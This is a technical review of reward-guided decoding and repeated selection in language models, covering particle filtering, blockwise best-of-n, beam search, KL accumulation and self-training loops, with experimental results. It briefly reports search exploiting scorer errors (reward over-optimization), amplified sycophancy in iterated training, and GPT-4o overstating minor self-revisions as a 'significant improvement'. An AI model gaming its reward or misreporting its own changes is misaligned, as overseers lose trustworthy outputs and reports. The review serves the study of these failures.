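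On the AIME, which has 30 problems a year, the results depend on the model and the year. Averaged over budgets from 2 to 32 particles, the entropic version raised the 7B model's score from 19.8% to 25.1% on the 2025 problems but lowered it from 21.6% to 21.0% on the 2024 problems. Giannone and colleagues write that the advantage is greatest with few particles, but their results for the 1.5B model on AIME 2024 show the opposite. The entropic version solved 3% of the problems with 2 or 4 particles, compared with 6% for the ordinary version, and 20% with 16 particles, compared with 10%. This fits the A/B example, where even a gentle rule cannot preserve the alternatives with only a handful of particles.

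Response length seems to matter more. With responses limited to 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-1.7B scored 18.9% on AIME 2025 with entropic filtering and 20.0% without it. With a limit of 12,000 tokens, it scored 38.9% with filtering and 26.6% without. Adding look-ahead raised the model's average score across budgets on the same test from 20.8% to 23.0%.

The added running time is moderate. With 32 particles and the 1.5B model on AIME 2024, ordinary particle filtering took 1.7 times as long as best-of-n. Entropic filtering took 1.37 times as long as ordinary filtering, or 1.53 times as long with look-ahead. Annealing itself requires no extra model calls, so the added time probably comes from longer responses.

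### Separate groups and repair moves

A simple precaution is to split the particles into groups that are resampled separately. On 100 MATH500 problems, Puri and colleagues found that several independent groups of 16 particles scaled better overall with budget than one large population. They also tried particle Gibbs, which runs the filter several times and carries one protected particle from each run into the next, but it showed no marked benefit at equal budgets.

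Another approach is to rewrite the copies. In *Sampling for Quality* (2026), Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues apply Metropolis–Hastings moves after resampling, but only to duplicated particles with low rewards. Each move regenerates the last few blocks of text. To choose between the old and new versions, the decoder samples several continuations of each to estimate how well it is likely to turn out, so every move takes a lot of computation.

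With Qwen2.5-7B the complete method scored 87.8% on HumanEval and 78.4% on MATH500. On HumanEval it beat the strongest other sampling method by 9.1 to 15.3 points across three models. These figures reflect both a reward signal and the repair moves, so we can't tell from them how much the moves contribute.

The SMC stage targets a reward-weighted version of low-temperature sampling, while the repair moves target a reward-weighted power distribution, which is different. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues chose this combination for speed, but a Metropolis–Hastings move preserves only its own target, so the combined method is not guaranteed to converge to either one. Both targets also include a reward factor for every prefix, as Puri and colleagues' target does.

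### Keeping lineages alive in diffusion models

Two further results concern masked diffusion language models, which do not generate text from left to right, so the numbers may not carry over to ordinary models.

*Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own confidence as the reward. A particle's weight is the product of the probabilities of the tokens it has accepted. The decoder has already drawn each token with that probability, so the weighting roughly squares it, much as the power distribution with α = 2 would. With four particles and 256-token responses, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 52.1% for LLaDA-1.5 and 56.4% for Dream-7B, up from 49.3% and 51.9% with ordinary decoding.

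Ahmadi and colleagues ran this procedure with 16 particles on GSM8K and counted how many of the original lineages survived to the end. Only 5.2 survived with LLaDA-1.5, and 1.1 with Dream-7B.

Chopthin, a resampling rule from 2016, splits heavy particles, thins out light ones at random and leaves the middle alone, so that no resulting weight is more than about 5.8 times another. This keeps the ESS at N/2 or above. Because the particles carry their unequal weights forward, the rule does not change the target. The second part, a floor, raises any weight below 1/N of the largest one to that level before resampling. This changes the target by giving weak particles more than their share. With 16 particles, the floor could move at most 48% of the total weight onto raised particles. In the measured runs, it moved about a tenth of that.

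With LLaDA-1.5 on GSM8K, the number of surviving lineages rose from 5.2 to 10.0. The share of problems with at least one correct particle rose in all 12 combinations of model, reward and benchmark, by 1.8 to 25.6 points. When a reward model picked the answer, accuracy improved in 11 of the 12, by at most 7.9 points for LLaDA-1.5 and 18.3 for Dream-7B. The remedy needs no additional model evaluations, so it adds the least computation of those described here. Selection remains a difficulty, because a correct particle does not improve accuracy if the reward model does not select it.

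### Is the output still mild?

A population can collapse without the output being optimized more strongly. In the A/B example with four particles and the bad scorer, the output's KL divergence from the base model is 0.12 nats, against 0.36 for the intended tilt, so by that measure the decoder is milder than intended. It has moved towards outputs with higher early scores, and its expected reward is 0.88, slightly below the base model's 0.90.

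Repeated resampling weakens the protection against rare outputs. If the decoder never resamples, no response's density ratio can exceed N, as with best-of-n. After resampling, all N particles may be copies of one favoured prefix, which gives that prefix N fresh attempts at the next step. With resampling after each of T steps, the bound rises to N^T, or about a million for four particles and ten steps. Accurate telescoping weights and many particles would keep the actual ratio close to that of the tilt, but this is not assured with a faulty scorer and few particles.

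Many systems end with a maximization. Luo and colleagues return the particle with the largest weight. Giannone and colleagues return the particle that the process reward model scores highest. The same model guided the search, so a scoring error that helped a particle survive can also help it be selected.

Using exact scores and no resampling isolates the effect. With 32 particles in the A/B example, returning one at random by weight comes close to the intended tilt, which has a KL divergence of 0.36 nats. Returning the top-weighted particle is the same as best-of-32, which produces the high-reward ending 99.99% of the time and has a KL divergence of 1.39 nats. Adding particles brings the random choice closer to the intended tilt, but it makes the top-weighted choice less mild by bringing it closer to pure maximization.

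If the decoder has resampled, the particle with the top weight may not be the best response, because resampling resets the weights to 1/N and they then reflect only what came afterwards. For some rewards, the choice of particle hardly matters. Under a yes-or-no reward, every sentence that passes has the same tilt weight, so choosing the top-weighted particle maximizes little. McCurdy, Hoover Vigly and colleagues (2026) always return the top-weighted particle in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo and Small Language Models*. They steer a model towards a grammatical construction using checks on unfinished text that take little compute and a strict yes-or-no check at the end, which raised the success rate of a model with 0.5 billion parameters from 58% to 98%.

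## How mild selection at every step adds up

A decoder that picks among a few candidates at each step stays close to the base model at that step. Over many steps, the KL divergences add and the density ratios multiply, so a run can end up far from anything the base model would produce.

### Sums and products

If a decoder q chooses token or step y_t after text s_t, the log density ratio of a response is a sum over steps:

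log(q(y)/p(y)) = Σ log(q(y_t | s_t) / p(y_t | s_t))

Averaging over responses from q gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ E_q[KL(q(· | s_t) ‖ p(· | s_t))]

The texts s_t are sampled from q, so each choice is weighted by how often the steered decoder reaches it. In the two-token A/B example, the per-token tilt shifts the distribution by 0.06 nats at the first token and by 0.37 nats at the second token after B. The steered decoder chooses B a third of the time, so the total shift is 0.06 + 0.37/3 ≈ 0.18 nats. If no single step can shift the distribution by more than κ nats, the total shift over a response of T steps is at most Tκ nats.

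The density ratio of a response is the product of its ratios at each step. If the ratio is at most 2 at each step, the ratio for a response of T steps can therefore be as high as 2^T, as Rohatgi and colleagues observed. A response can reach that limit only if every token in it had a base probability of one half or less. A token with a base probability of 0.99 can become at most about 1% more likely.

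The sum and the product can make the same decoder look very different. Suppose the base model writes 100 fair coin flips and the decoder raises the probability of heads to 0.6. Each flip adds 0.02 nats, for a total of 2 nats. A typical sequence therefore has a density ratio of around e², or about 7. The sequence of 100 heads becomes about 80 million (1.2¹⁰⁰) times as likely, although it remains extremely rare.

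For best-of-n on blocks of B tokens, the chain rule gives

KL ≤ (log n − (n−1)/n) · T/B,

where T counts tokens. *CoDe* (2025), which applies blockwise selection to diffusion models, proves this bound for denoising steps by adapting an argument from Beirami and colleagues. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports such bounds for a chat model steered in blocks of 16 tokens. They rise from 2.9 nats with 2 candidates per block to 27.7 nats with 16, which corresponds to about 15 blocks per response. A single choice among 16 complete responses would move the model at most 1.8 nats.

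### One hundred choices among four

Suppose a run has 100 steps with independent, normally distributed rewards, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At every step the system draws four candidates and keeps the best.

The best of four such draws averages 1.03, so the total averages 103. Under the base model, the total has mean 0 and standard deviation √100 = 10. Selection therefore raises the average total by 10.3 standard deviations, to a level the base model reaches with probability about 4 × 10⁻²⁵.

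Each best-of-4 choice adds 0.64 nats, and the whole run adds up to 64. The system would need to draw about 10²⁸ complete runs and keep the best one to move that far. Matching only the average reward would take about 10²⁴ runs, because best-of-4 uses more nats than necessary to reach that reward. A tilt reaches the same average with 53 nats.

Best-of-4 over whole runs also generates 400 steps but gains only 1.03 standard deviations, or 10.3 points, because it has to accept each run's good and bad steps together. Stepwise selection can combine the best steps from different candidates, which amounts to finding the best of 4¹⁰⁰ possible runs, or about 10⁶⁰. Its average total grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, while the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √T, so the gain is 1.03 · √T standard deviations.

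### What stays fixed as runs get longer

When rewards are independent and additive, tilting each step gives the same distribution as tilting the whole run, so this comparison does not show that local selection is inherently stronger than global selection. If the rewards are normal with variance 1, either tilt raises the average reward at every step by 1/β. At β = 1, either tilt raises the total reward over 100 steps by 10 standard deviations, with a KL divergence of 50 nats from the original distribution.

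Both tilts also strengthen with length, because a longer run has a larger total reward to multiply. The effect of length depends on which quantity stays fixed as T grows. The table compares four choices that all match a tilt with β = 1 when T is 1.

| Held fixed | β applied to the summed reward | Gain in standard deviations of the total | Total KL in nats | At T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β on the sum | 1 | √T | T/2 | 10 SD, 50 nats |
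| β on the average | T | 1/√T | 1/(2T) | 0.1 SD, 0.005 nats |
| KL per step | 1 | √T | T/2 | 10 SD, 50 nats |
| Total KL | √T | 1 | 1/2 | 1 SD, 0.5 nats |

Fixing β on the sum and fixing the KL per step give the same result here only because all steps are alike. If the rewards vary more at some steps than at others, a fixed β moves the model further at the steps with more variation, while a fixed KL per step moves it by the same amount at every step.

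Best-of-4 at every step fixes the KL per step, and best-of-4 over whole runs fixes the total KL. The large gap between them in the 100-step example therefore comes from the different amounts of optimization they allow. To keep the total KL constant with a tilt, a developer would have to raise β in proportion to √T.

The strength of a tilt depends on the scale of the reward as well as on β. In Rohatgi and colleagues' late-scorer example, the reward is the average of T bits and β is 1/T, which gives the same tilt as using the sum of the bits with β = 1. The decoder's shortfall on the KL-penalized objective therefore stays at 0.12 as responses get longer, while its divergence from the target keeps growing.

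Whole-run best-of-n can keep up with a fixed β only if n grows exponentially with length. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the limiting KL divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilt when n is about e^(δT). For the normal rewards above, its formula reduces to

(√δ − 1/(β√2))².

This is zero when δ = 1/(2β²), which is the tilt's KL divergence per step. At β = 1, matching the tilt in this sense over 100 steps takes about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, candidates.

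### When the gains add up more slowly

Real steps are rarely independent. Suppose half the variance of every step's reward comes from an approach the model chooses before the first selection, so any two steps have a correlation of 0.5. Best-of-4 at each step can improve only the other half, and the total rises by 73 points instead of 103. The standard deviation of the total grows to 71, because a good or bad approach affects all 100 steps, so the gain is now 1.02 standard deviations. Best-of-4 over whole runs also gains 73 points, since it can choose between approaches, but it moves at most 0.64 nats, compared with 64 for the stepwise selector.

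Early choices can also limit later ones. If the first step determines everything that follows, later candidates are identical and 100 rounds of selection have the same effect as one. An early choice can even rule out a better ending. In the A/B example, always taking the higher immediate reward moves the decoder 0.69 nats from the base model and gives it less reward than the base model gets.

Errors in the scores reduce the gain in true reward without reducing the KL divergence. If the correlation between score and true reward is 0.5, best-of-4 gains half as much at every step, or 5.1 standard deviations in total in the independent example, and if the correlation is zero it gains nothing. The KL divergence is 64 nats in both cases, because it depends on how strongly the system selects and not on whether the scores are right.

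Reward-guided decoding offers some evidence of this. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first steered every token. One reward-guided method, ARGS, lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score on helpfulness prompts from 1.81 to −9.57 but improved its score on harmful requests from −6.47 to −3.51. A scorer trained to evaluate unfinished text raised both scores, to 5.53 and 16.25.

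They then used the trained scorer only where the base model was uncertain about the next token. For nearly all models, the best results came from steering between 20% and 80% of tokens. Steering more tokens didn't help further and sometimes lowered quality. When they steered every token, a stronger tilt clearly reduced the helpfulness scores of two Qwen3 models. They attribute this to noise in the scores and to conflict with the base model's distribution.

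Weaker steering overall can't be the whole explanation, because choosing the same share of tokens at random worked less well. The judge was a reward model from the same series as the one that supplied the training rewards, so the two may share some errors. A check with GPT-4o on representative settings showed the same trends.

### A shift concentrated in a few tokens

Reinforcement learning also tends to leave a model's next-token distribution nearly unchanged at most positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained on problems with checkable answers. In the trained models' solutions to competition problems, the difference between the original and trained models' distributions was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO, which had no KL penalty. On average, the difference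 was largest at the beginning of a solution and rose slightly again near the end. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, changed the distribution at many more positions.

To test whether these few positions mattered, the team had the base model write the solutions but used the trained model's tokens where the two models differed most. They also tried the reverse. The table gives accuracies on AIME 2024 in percent.

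| Main writer | Tokens taken from | Tokens changed | Share of response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2 | over 25 |
| SimpleRL | Base model | 29 | 5% | 25.5 | under 8.3 |
| Base model | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2 | over 44 |
| DAPO | Base model | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8 | under 8.5 |

Even the first few swaps had a measurable effect, because they influenced everything the main model generated afterwards. Accuracy then changed gradually with more swaps, so the gains did not depend on a single token.

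The T that matters is therefore closer to the number of real decisions than to the number of tokens. But a few decisions can still produce a large shift. If training doubled the probability of the chosen token at only 38 positions, the density ratio of the response would be 2³⁸, or about 270 billion. The measurements do not give the actual total shift because they use Jensen–Shannon divergence, which never exceeds log 2 and does not add over steps as KL does.

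*Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) calculates the benefit of steering some steps more than others in diffusion language models, where the chain rule applies to denoising steps. A small intervention of strength α_t at step t produces a gain of about s_t · α_t and adds about c_t · α_t²/2 to the KL divergence. The gain for a given total KL is largest when α_t is proportional to s_t/c_t. If only one of ten steps affects the desired attribute and all ten have the same c_t, steering only that step gives √10, or about 3.2, times the gain of steering all ten equally at the same total KL.

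The timing differs between attributes. In one model, half of the features associated with a text's topic had emerged after 2% of the process, compared with 23% for sentiment. In seven steering tasks on four models, schedules that followed this timing balanced control and quality better than uniform ones. A reward tilt with accurate scores similarly concentrates its effect on certain steps, since it leaves a step unchanged when all the candidates have equal prospects.

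### Repeating the whole selection

Selection can also repeat on complete outputs. Tilting an already tilted distribution multiplies in the same weight again, so k rounds give

p(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β),

up to the normalizer. This is a single tilt with β/k. In the dinner example, four rounds at β = 1 produce the distribution at β = 0.25, where risotto has a probability of 0.972. If the reward changes from round to round, the exponents add, and the weight is exp((r₁ + … + r_k)/β).

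Repeated best-of-n strengthens selection faster. After one round, a response's rank u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so a fraction uⁿ of the selected responses score below it. A second round selects from this better population, and the density becomes n²·u^(n²−1), which is best-of-n². Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) note in *BOND* that k rounds of best-of-n equal one round of best-of-n^k. Their training method uses this by repeatedly training a model to imitate the better of two of its own recent outputs, which avoids drawing many candidates at once.

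The KL divergences between successive rounds do not add up to the distance from the base model, because the chain rule applies to successive choices within one output. Ten rounds of best-of-2 each move 0.19 nats from the round before, which sums to 1.9 nats. Together they are equivalent to best-of-1,024, which is 5.9 nats from the base model.

The effect of repeated selection depends on whether each round starts over, extends the previous choice or changes the model. The next table shows the results of applying best-of-4 a hundred times in each of these ways, assuming normally distributed total rewards.

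| Repeated 100 times | Equivalent selection over whole runs | KL from base, in nats | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw four new runs and keep the best so far | Best-of-400 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Choose the next step of one run | – | 64 | 10.3 |
| Retrain on selected runs | Best-of-4¹⁰⁰ | 138 | 16.5 |

Independent retries are the mildest because all candidates come from the base model. A revision loop resembles stepwise selection if each draft builds on the best one so far. The retraining row assumes the model learns the selected distribution perfectly every time.

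### Training on selected outputs

Selection and retraining already happen outside deliberate training. Image generators often offer four pictures for a prompt, users keep one, and the favourites end up in datasets for later models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models a user who picks one of K outputs with probability proportional to exp(r). The next model trains only on the picks. As K grows, the result of t rounds approaches that of a single tilt with β = 1/t, even though no one computes a reward or applies a tilt. With a finite K, one round can make an output at most K times as likely.

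They prove that the process converges to the outputs with the highest reward and that the variance of the reward goes to zero. Selection can raise the average reward only when rewards vary, so the gains shrink as well. In the dinner example, the average reward over four rounds goes from 0.70 to 1.35, 1.76, 1.92 and 1.97. We would therefore expect diminishing gains even if every round tilts the model perfectly.

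Ferbach and colleagues prove that mixing in original data keeps the KL divergence from the reference distribution bounded. If half the data in every round is original, each output always keeps at least half of its original probability. This prevents a complete loss of diversity, but a rare output can still become common. Suppose that, with the same half-original mix, people choose among four sampled outputs, and one output has a probability of one in a million but always wins when it appears. Its probability roughly doubles each round and exceeds 40% after about 21 rounds.

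A follow-up, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), lets preferences change in response to the model's outputs. It identifies drifting preferences and collapsing diversity as the main risks and finds that original data stabilizes the process.

Without selection, there is little reason to expect a trait to grow. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained a new copy of the initial model on the previous copy's outputs. When the outputs were documents, the trait clearly strengthened in only 12 of 270 trials. When they were chat responses, adding two examples to the 24 that had instilled the trait turned one case of growth into decay. Where traits did grow, the text usually became less coherent, and in one case the responses ended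 up as mostly emojis.

Preference training had a different effect. Roe and colleagues used DPO to train each model to prefer the previous model's responses to the initial model's. Traits often grew from cycle to cycle when training continued from the previous model, until some runs reached an extreme, but they mostly didn't grow when each cycle restarted from the initial model.

Restarting may help only because each cycle trains for a limited time. At the exact optimum of this loss, a cycle would multiply the log ratio between the current and initial models by 1/β if it restarts, and by 1 + 1/β if it continues. With β = 0.1, one of the values used, both would amplify the trait strongly. The only restarting configuration that amplified the trait used a large dataset and a constant learning rate. This fits the explanation, but its scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

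### Why later rounds often stop helping

Many self-training methods keep only solutions with a correct final answer. An exact filter has its full effect in one round, since every solution that passes has the same weight and filtering again changes nothing. Later rounds can help only if the first round of training didn't achieve that full effect or if the model has learned to solve new problems.

The results match this pattern fairly well. *Better, Faster* (2026) extended two such methods, STaR and ReST-EM, to five rounds on medical questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, possibly because the models overfitted to easy examples. A version that collected more difficult examples kept improving, though by less each round. *ImProver 2* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite formal proofs, made most of its gains in the first two or three rounds, then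 levelled off or declined. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) notes the same stalling or reversal in several other self-training studies and says there is still no unified explanation.

Updating the reward between rounds can keep later rounds useful. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training. In each round, a small language model produced new responses, a larger reward model compared them in place of people, and the researchers trained a new proxy reward on the comparisons. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. The proxy's errors became less harmful over the rounds, which would not happen if every round tilted towards the same faulty reward. Gains still shrank after the third round for most methods, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

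Revision loops may not select at all. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) lists as a known limitation that feedback loops don't consistently improve outputs. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o repeatedly revised its own system prompt. Typically, about 30% of the distinct words in each version were new, even when no test had shown a fault in the previous one. GPT-4o described one revision as a "significant improvement" though it had mostly replaced adjectives and section labels. A loop like this can keep moving away from its starting point without gaining reward, as selection with uninformative scores does.

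In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested repeated optimization of the prompts and code around an agent. Each method first optimized the agent on one set of terminal tasks, then got a second budget to optimize it on a larger set that included new tasks. The table gives pass rates in percent.

| Method | First set, after round 1 | Larger set, before round 2 | Larger set, after round 2 |
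|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 62.5 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| GEPA | 70.8 | 54.5 | 72.7 |
| Meta Harness | 66.6 | 68.2 | 59.1 |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2 | 72.7 | 77.3 |

GEPA's first-round changes did not carry over to the new tasks, apparently because it had written details of particular tasks into the prompt. Meta Harness did worse in the second round. RELAI-VCL, which rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do, improved on its earlier result. RELAI-VCL is a product of the researchers' own company. The percentages imply that the larger set had only 22 tasks, with two attempts at each, so the drop for Meta Harness is four more failed attempts and the second-round gain for RELAI-VCL is two more successes.

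## Selecting among candidate steps: what experiments show

Repeated selection can take a model far from its starting point, which should improve its answers if the scores are right but could make them worse if the scores are wrong. Researchers have tested this with real scorers, mostly on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer.

### From single tokens to complete responses

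Blockwise best-of-n samples n continuations of B tokens, keeps the highest-scoring one, and repeats. With B = 1, it chooses among n sampled tokens, and if n is large enough, it picks the highest-scoring token even if that token is improbable under the base model. A per-token tilt would still factor in the base probability. When one block covers the whole response, the scorer only has to rate finished text.

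Soft best-of-n scores the same candidates but keeps one at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/β). As n grows, the choice approaches a tilt of that step with the score as its reward. One-token steps then give the per-token tilt, and a step that covers the entire response gives the whole-response tilt. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, quote a bound on the remaining gap. If w is the tilt weight of a candidate drawn from the base model,

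KL(tilt ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ log(1 + Var(w) / (n · E[w]²)).

For complete responses in the two-token A/B example, the bound is 0.19 nats with four candidates and 0.05 with sixteen.

Beam search with a process reward model samples n first steps, usually lines or paragraphs of reasoning, and keeps the k with the highest scores. It then samples n/k next steps for each and repeats the selection until the solutions are complete. With k = 1, this is blockwise best-of-n, and if one step covers the whole response, the scorer ranks n finished responses. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that beam search brings Qwen2.5-3B to about the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B on three mathematics datasets.

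Always keeping the top candidate can reduce reward even when every score is exact. Suppose A's reward in the A/B example is log 6 instead of log 2. A then has value 6 and B still has value 5, so a selector choosing between them always keeps A, for a reward of 1.79. Sampling from the whole-response tilt gives an average reward of 1.88, because it reaches B's high-reward ending 41% of the time. Rohatgi and colleagues also give a case in which an algorithm designed to maximize reward gets less reward than one designed to sample.

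Pruning by likelihood can also discard the best response. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that for some models, a beam search that keeps one path does so with probability at least 3/4, however many candidates it samples.

### Block length at equal KL

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, compared blockwise and whole-response selection using a small PaLM 2 model and a scorer fine-tuned from it. Their first reward was response length, so the reward and the true goal were the same. Choosing among 6 candidates for each block produced about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50 over whole responses. The KL formula suggests that blockwise selection needed fewer candidates because KL divergence adds up across blocks, not because each nat gained more reward. Best-of-50 moves a model at most 2.93 nats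 and best-of-6 at most 0.96, so three blocks of best-of-6 can move it about as far.

The other rewards were learned, one for helpful and harmless dialogue and one for summaries. A larger PaLM 2 model judged how often the steered output beat the base model's. On dialogue, steering every token hardly helped, and blockwise selection did much better. On both tasks, however, blockwise selection won less often than best-of-n at the same KL divergence.

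Scorer error probably explains part of blockwise selection's shortfall against best-of-n. On complete test dialogues, the blockwise scorer matched human preferences 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used in best-of-n. In the length test, blockwise selection matched best-of-n only with the less noisy of two scorers. But blockwise selection also matched best-of-n when Mudgal and colleagues applied the dialogue scorer, without retraining, to a different PaLM 2 model, so the method does not always fall short.

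In dialogue experiments with block lengths of up to 32 tokens, shorter blocks generally won less often at the same KL divergence. This may not be evidence against local selection, because the KL values are upper bounds added over blocks. With four candidates and a 96-token response, the bound is 1.9 nats for 32-token blocks and 7.6 nats for 8-token blocks. Short candidates are more likely to be identical, which makes the formula overestimate the divergence, so the comparison may be biased against short blocks.

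### Beam search and best-of-n at equal budgets

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared the two methods at equal budgets of up to 256 solutions per question, on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. PaLM 2-S* wrote the solutions, and the process reward model estimated the chance that PaLM 2-S* would reach the correct answer from each step. To choose a final answer, both methods added up the scores of all solutions with the same answer and returned the answer with the highest total.

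Beam search did much better than best-of-n at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell below best-of-n. Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five groups by how often the base model solved them and compared budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse with larger budgets while best-of-n did not. On the next two, beam search stayed ahead, and on the hardest group no method helped much.

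Their explanation is that the scorer is mostly right about easy questions, so stronger search mainly amplifies its scoring errors. Some solutions found by search ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. These examples suggest that the search exploited the scorer, but they don't show how often it did.

Since both methods used the same scorer, the decline on easy questions must come from selecting during generation. This decline is the best evidence here for accumulated over-optimization. Loss of variety could also contribute, because the final totals work like a vote, and solutions that share early steps share any mistakes in them.

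A third method, lookahead search, generated up to three further steps before scoring each candidate and generally did worst. Snell and colleagues take this as a sign that the strongest optimizer exploits the scorer most. But they counted the extra steps toward lookahead's budget, so with three extra steps, a budget of 256 allowed only 64 solutions. Lookahead could instead have done worst because it searched fewer solutions.

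### Accuracy and variety on bracket strings

Rohatgi and colleagues also tested block-by-block selection on the Dyck grammar task they had used for VGB, the decoder that can delete tokens. They used blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens, with 2 to 32 candidates per block. The model had 16 brackets left to write, so the longest block covered the entire completion. One set of decoders kept the highest-scoring block, and another accepted blocks with probability proportional to their scores. With up to 32 candidates, these decoders could query the base model about as many times as VGB did, so the comparison is at nearly equal compute.

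No setting beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of distinct correct answers. Long and short blocks have different weaknesses. When the block is the whole response, selection can succeed only if at least one candidate is entirely correct. The base model completes this string correctly only 2.8% of the time, so a set of 32 candidates includes a correct one about 60% of the time. Even a perfect scorer could therefore be correct only about 60% of the time, while VGB was correct 93% of the time.

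With short blocks, a decoder can avoid this limit by assembling a correct string from good pieces. But when each block is a single token, 32 draws usually include every likely bracket, so a decoder that keeps the best one makes nearly the same choice every time. This probably explains why such a decoder could match VGB's accuracy only with much less variety.

### More finished solutions, fewer solved problems

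Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling at an equal number of finished solutions, using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and MATH. They tested two types of scorer, one that estimated the chance of reaching a correct answer and one that judged whether each step was correct. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was correct.

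Search was ahead of repeated sampling with one finished solution. On MATH, search with the first type of scorer fell behind at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 percentage points at 32. On GSM8K, search with the second type was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. These gaps understate search's disadvantage, because it generated eight candidate steps for every path it kept and so produced far more text than repeated sampling.

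Coverage still rose as search returned more solutions, but more slowly than with repeated sampling. In some runs where Yu and colleagues kept eight paths, quality fell when they gave the scorer more candidates. To find out why, they sampled 4 or 16 completions of each discarded partial solution to see whether it could still lead to a correct answer. With 64 candidates and the first type of scorer, search had discarded every workable path in 77% to 89% of its failures.

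Scorer error and loss of variety combine here, because the scorer ranks the workable paths too low and pruning then removes them permanently. Search fell further behind on harder and less familiar problems. With DeepSeekMath and 32 solutions, search with the first scorer trailed by 3 points on the easiest MATH problems, by 24 on the hardest, and by 33 on the hardest when training had excluded them. But these results measure coverage, which rewards variety directly, so they do not establish that the single answer a user receives gets worse.

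### Noise and systematic error

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, compared two scorers using the same model and search method on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. The search generated k continuations of each of k partial solutions and kept the best k of the k² candidates. One scorer was the model's perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model, with lower values preferred. The other was Math-Shepherd, a process reward model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent.

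| Scorer | Model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Perplexity | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Perplexity | Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Math-Shepherd | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Math-Shepherd | Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

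Accuracy stayed level or fell as the number of candidates per step grew when perplexity was used to choose among them. With the process reward model, accuracy was highest at 16 candidates, the largest number tested, so any turning point lies beyond that. The declines with perplexity are uncertain, since Llama's drop of 5.4 points is only about one and a half standard errors.

Dalal and colleagues explain the difference by noise. In their model, one candidate is correct, the others are worse by Δ, and every score has a normal error with standard deviation σ. The highest of n − 1 wrong scores then exceeds their average by about σ · √(2 log(n−1)). They infer that search helps only while this is below Δ, which sets a limit of

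n = 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²)).

But the inference doesn't follow. With Δ = σ, the limit is 2.6 candidates, yet the correct candidate still has the highest score among 16 candidates 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. Noise that affects all candidates alike weakens selection but cannot make it worse than choosing at random. If the decline with perplexity is real, the scores must systematically favour wrong answers, for example because some mistakes are more fluent than the correct reasoning.

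### Up to 256 candidates at every step

Geuter and colleagues used soft best-of-n at each reasoning step, with a stronger process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Their β, after conversion, is 0.05, and scores range from 0 to 1. A candidate that scores 0.1 higher than another is about seven times as likely to be chosen, so the method is close to keeping the highest-scoring candidate. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five benchmarks, four in mathematics and one in science and technology.

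| Model | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4 | 55.5 | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.2 | 61.3 | 62.1 | 62.4 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.5 | 56.6 | 58.5 | 59.7 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 | 69.6 | 70.0 |

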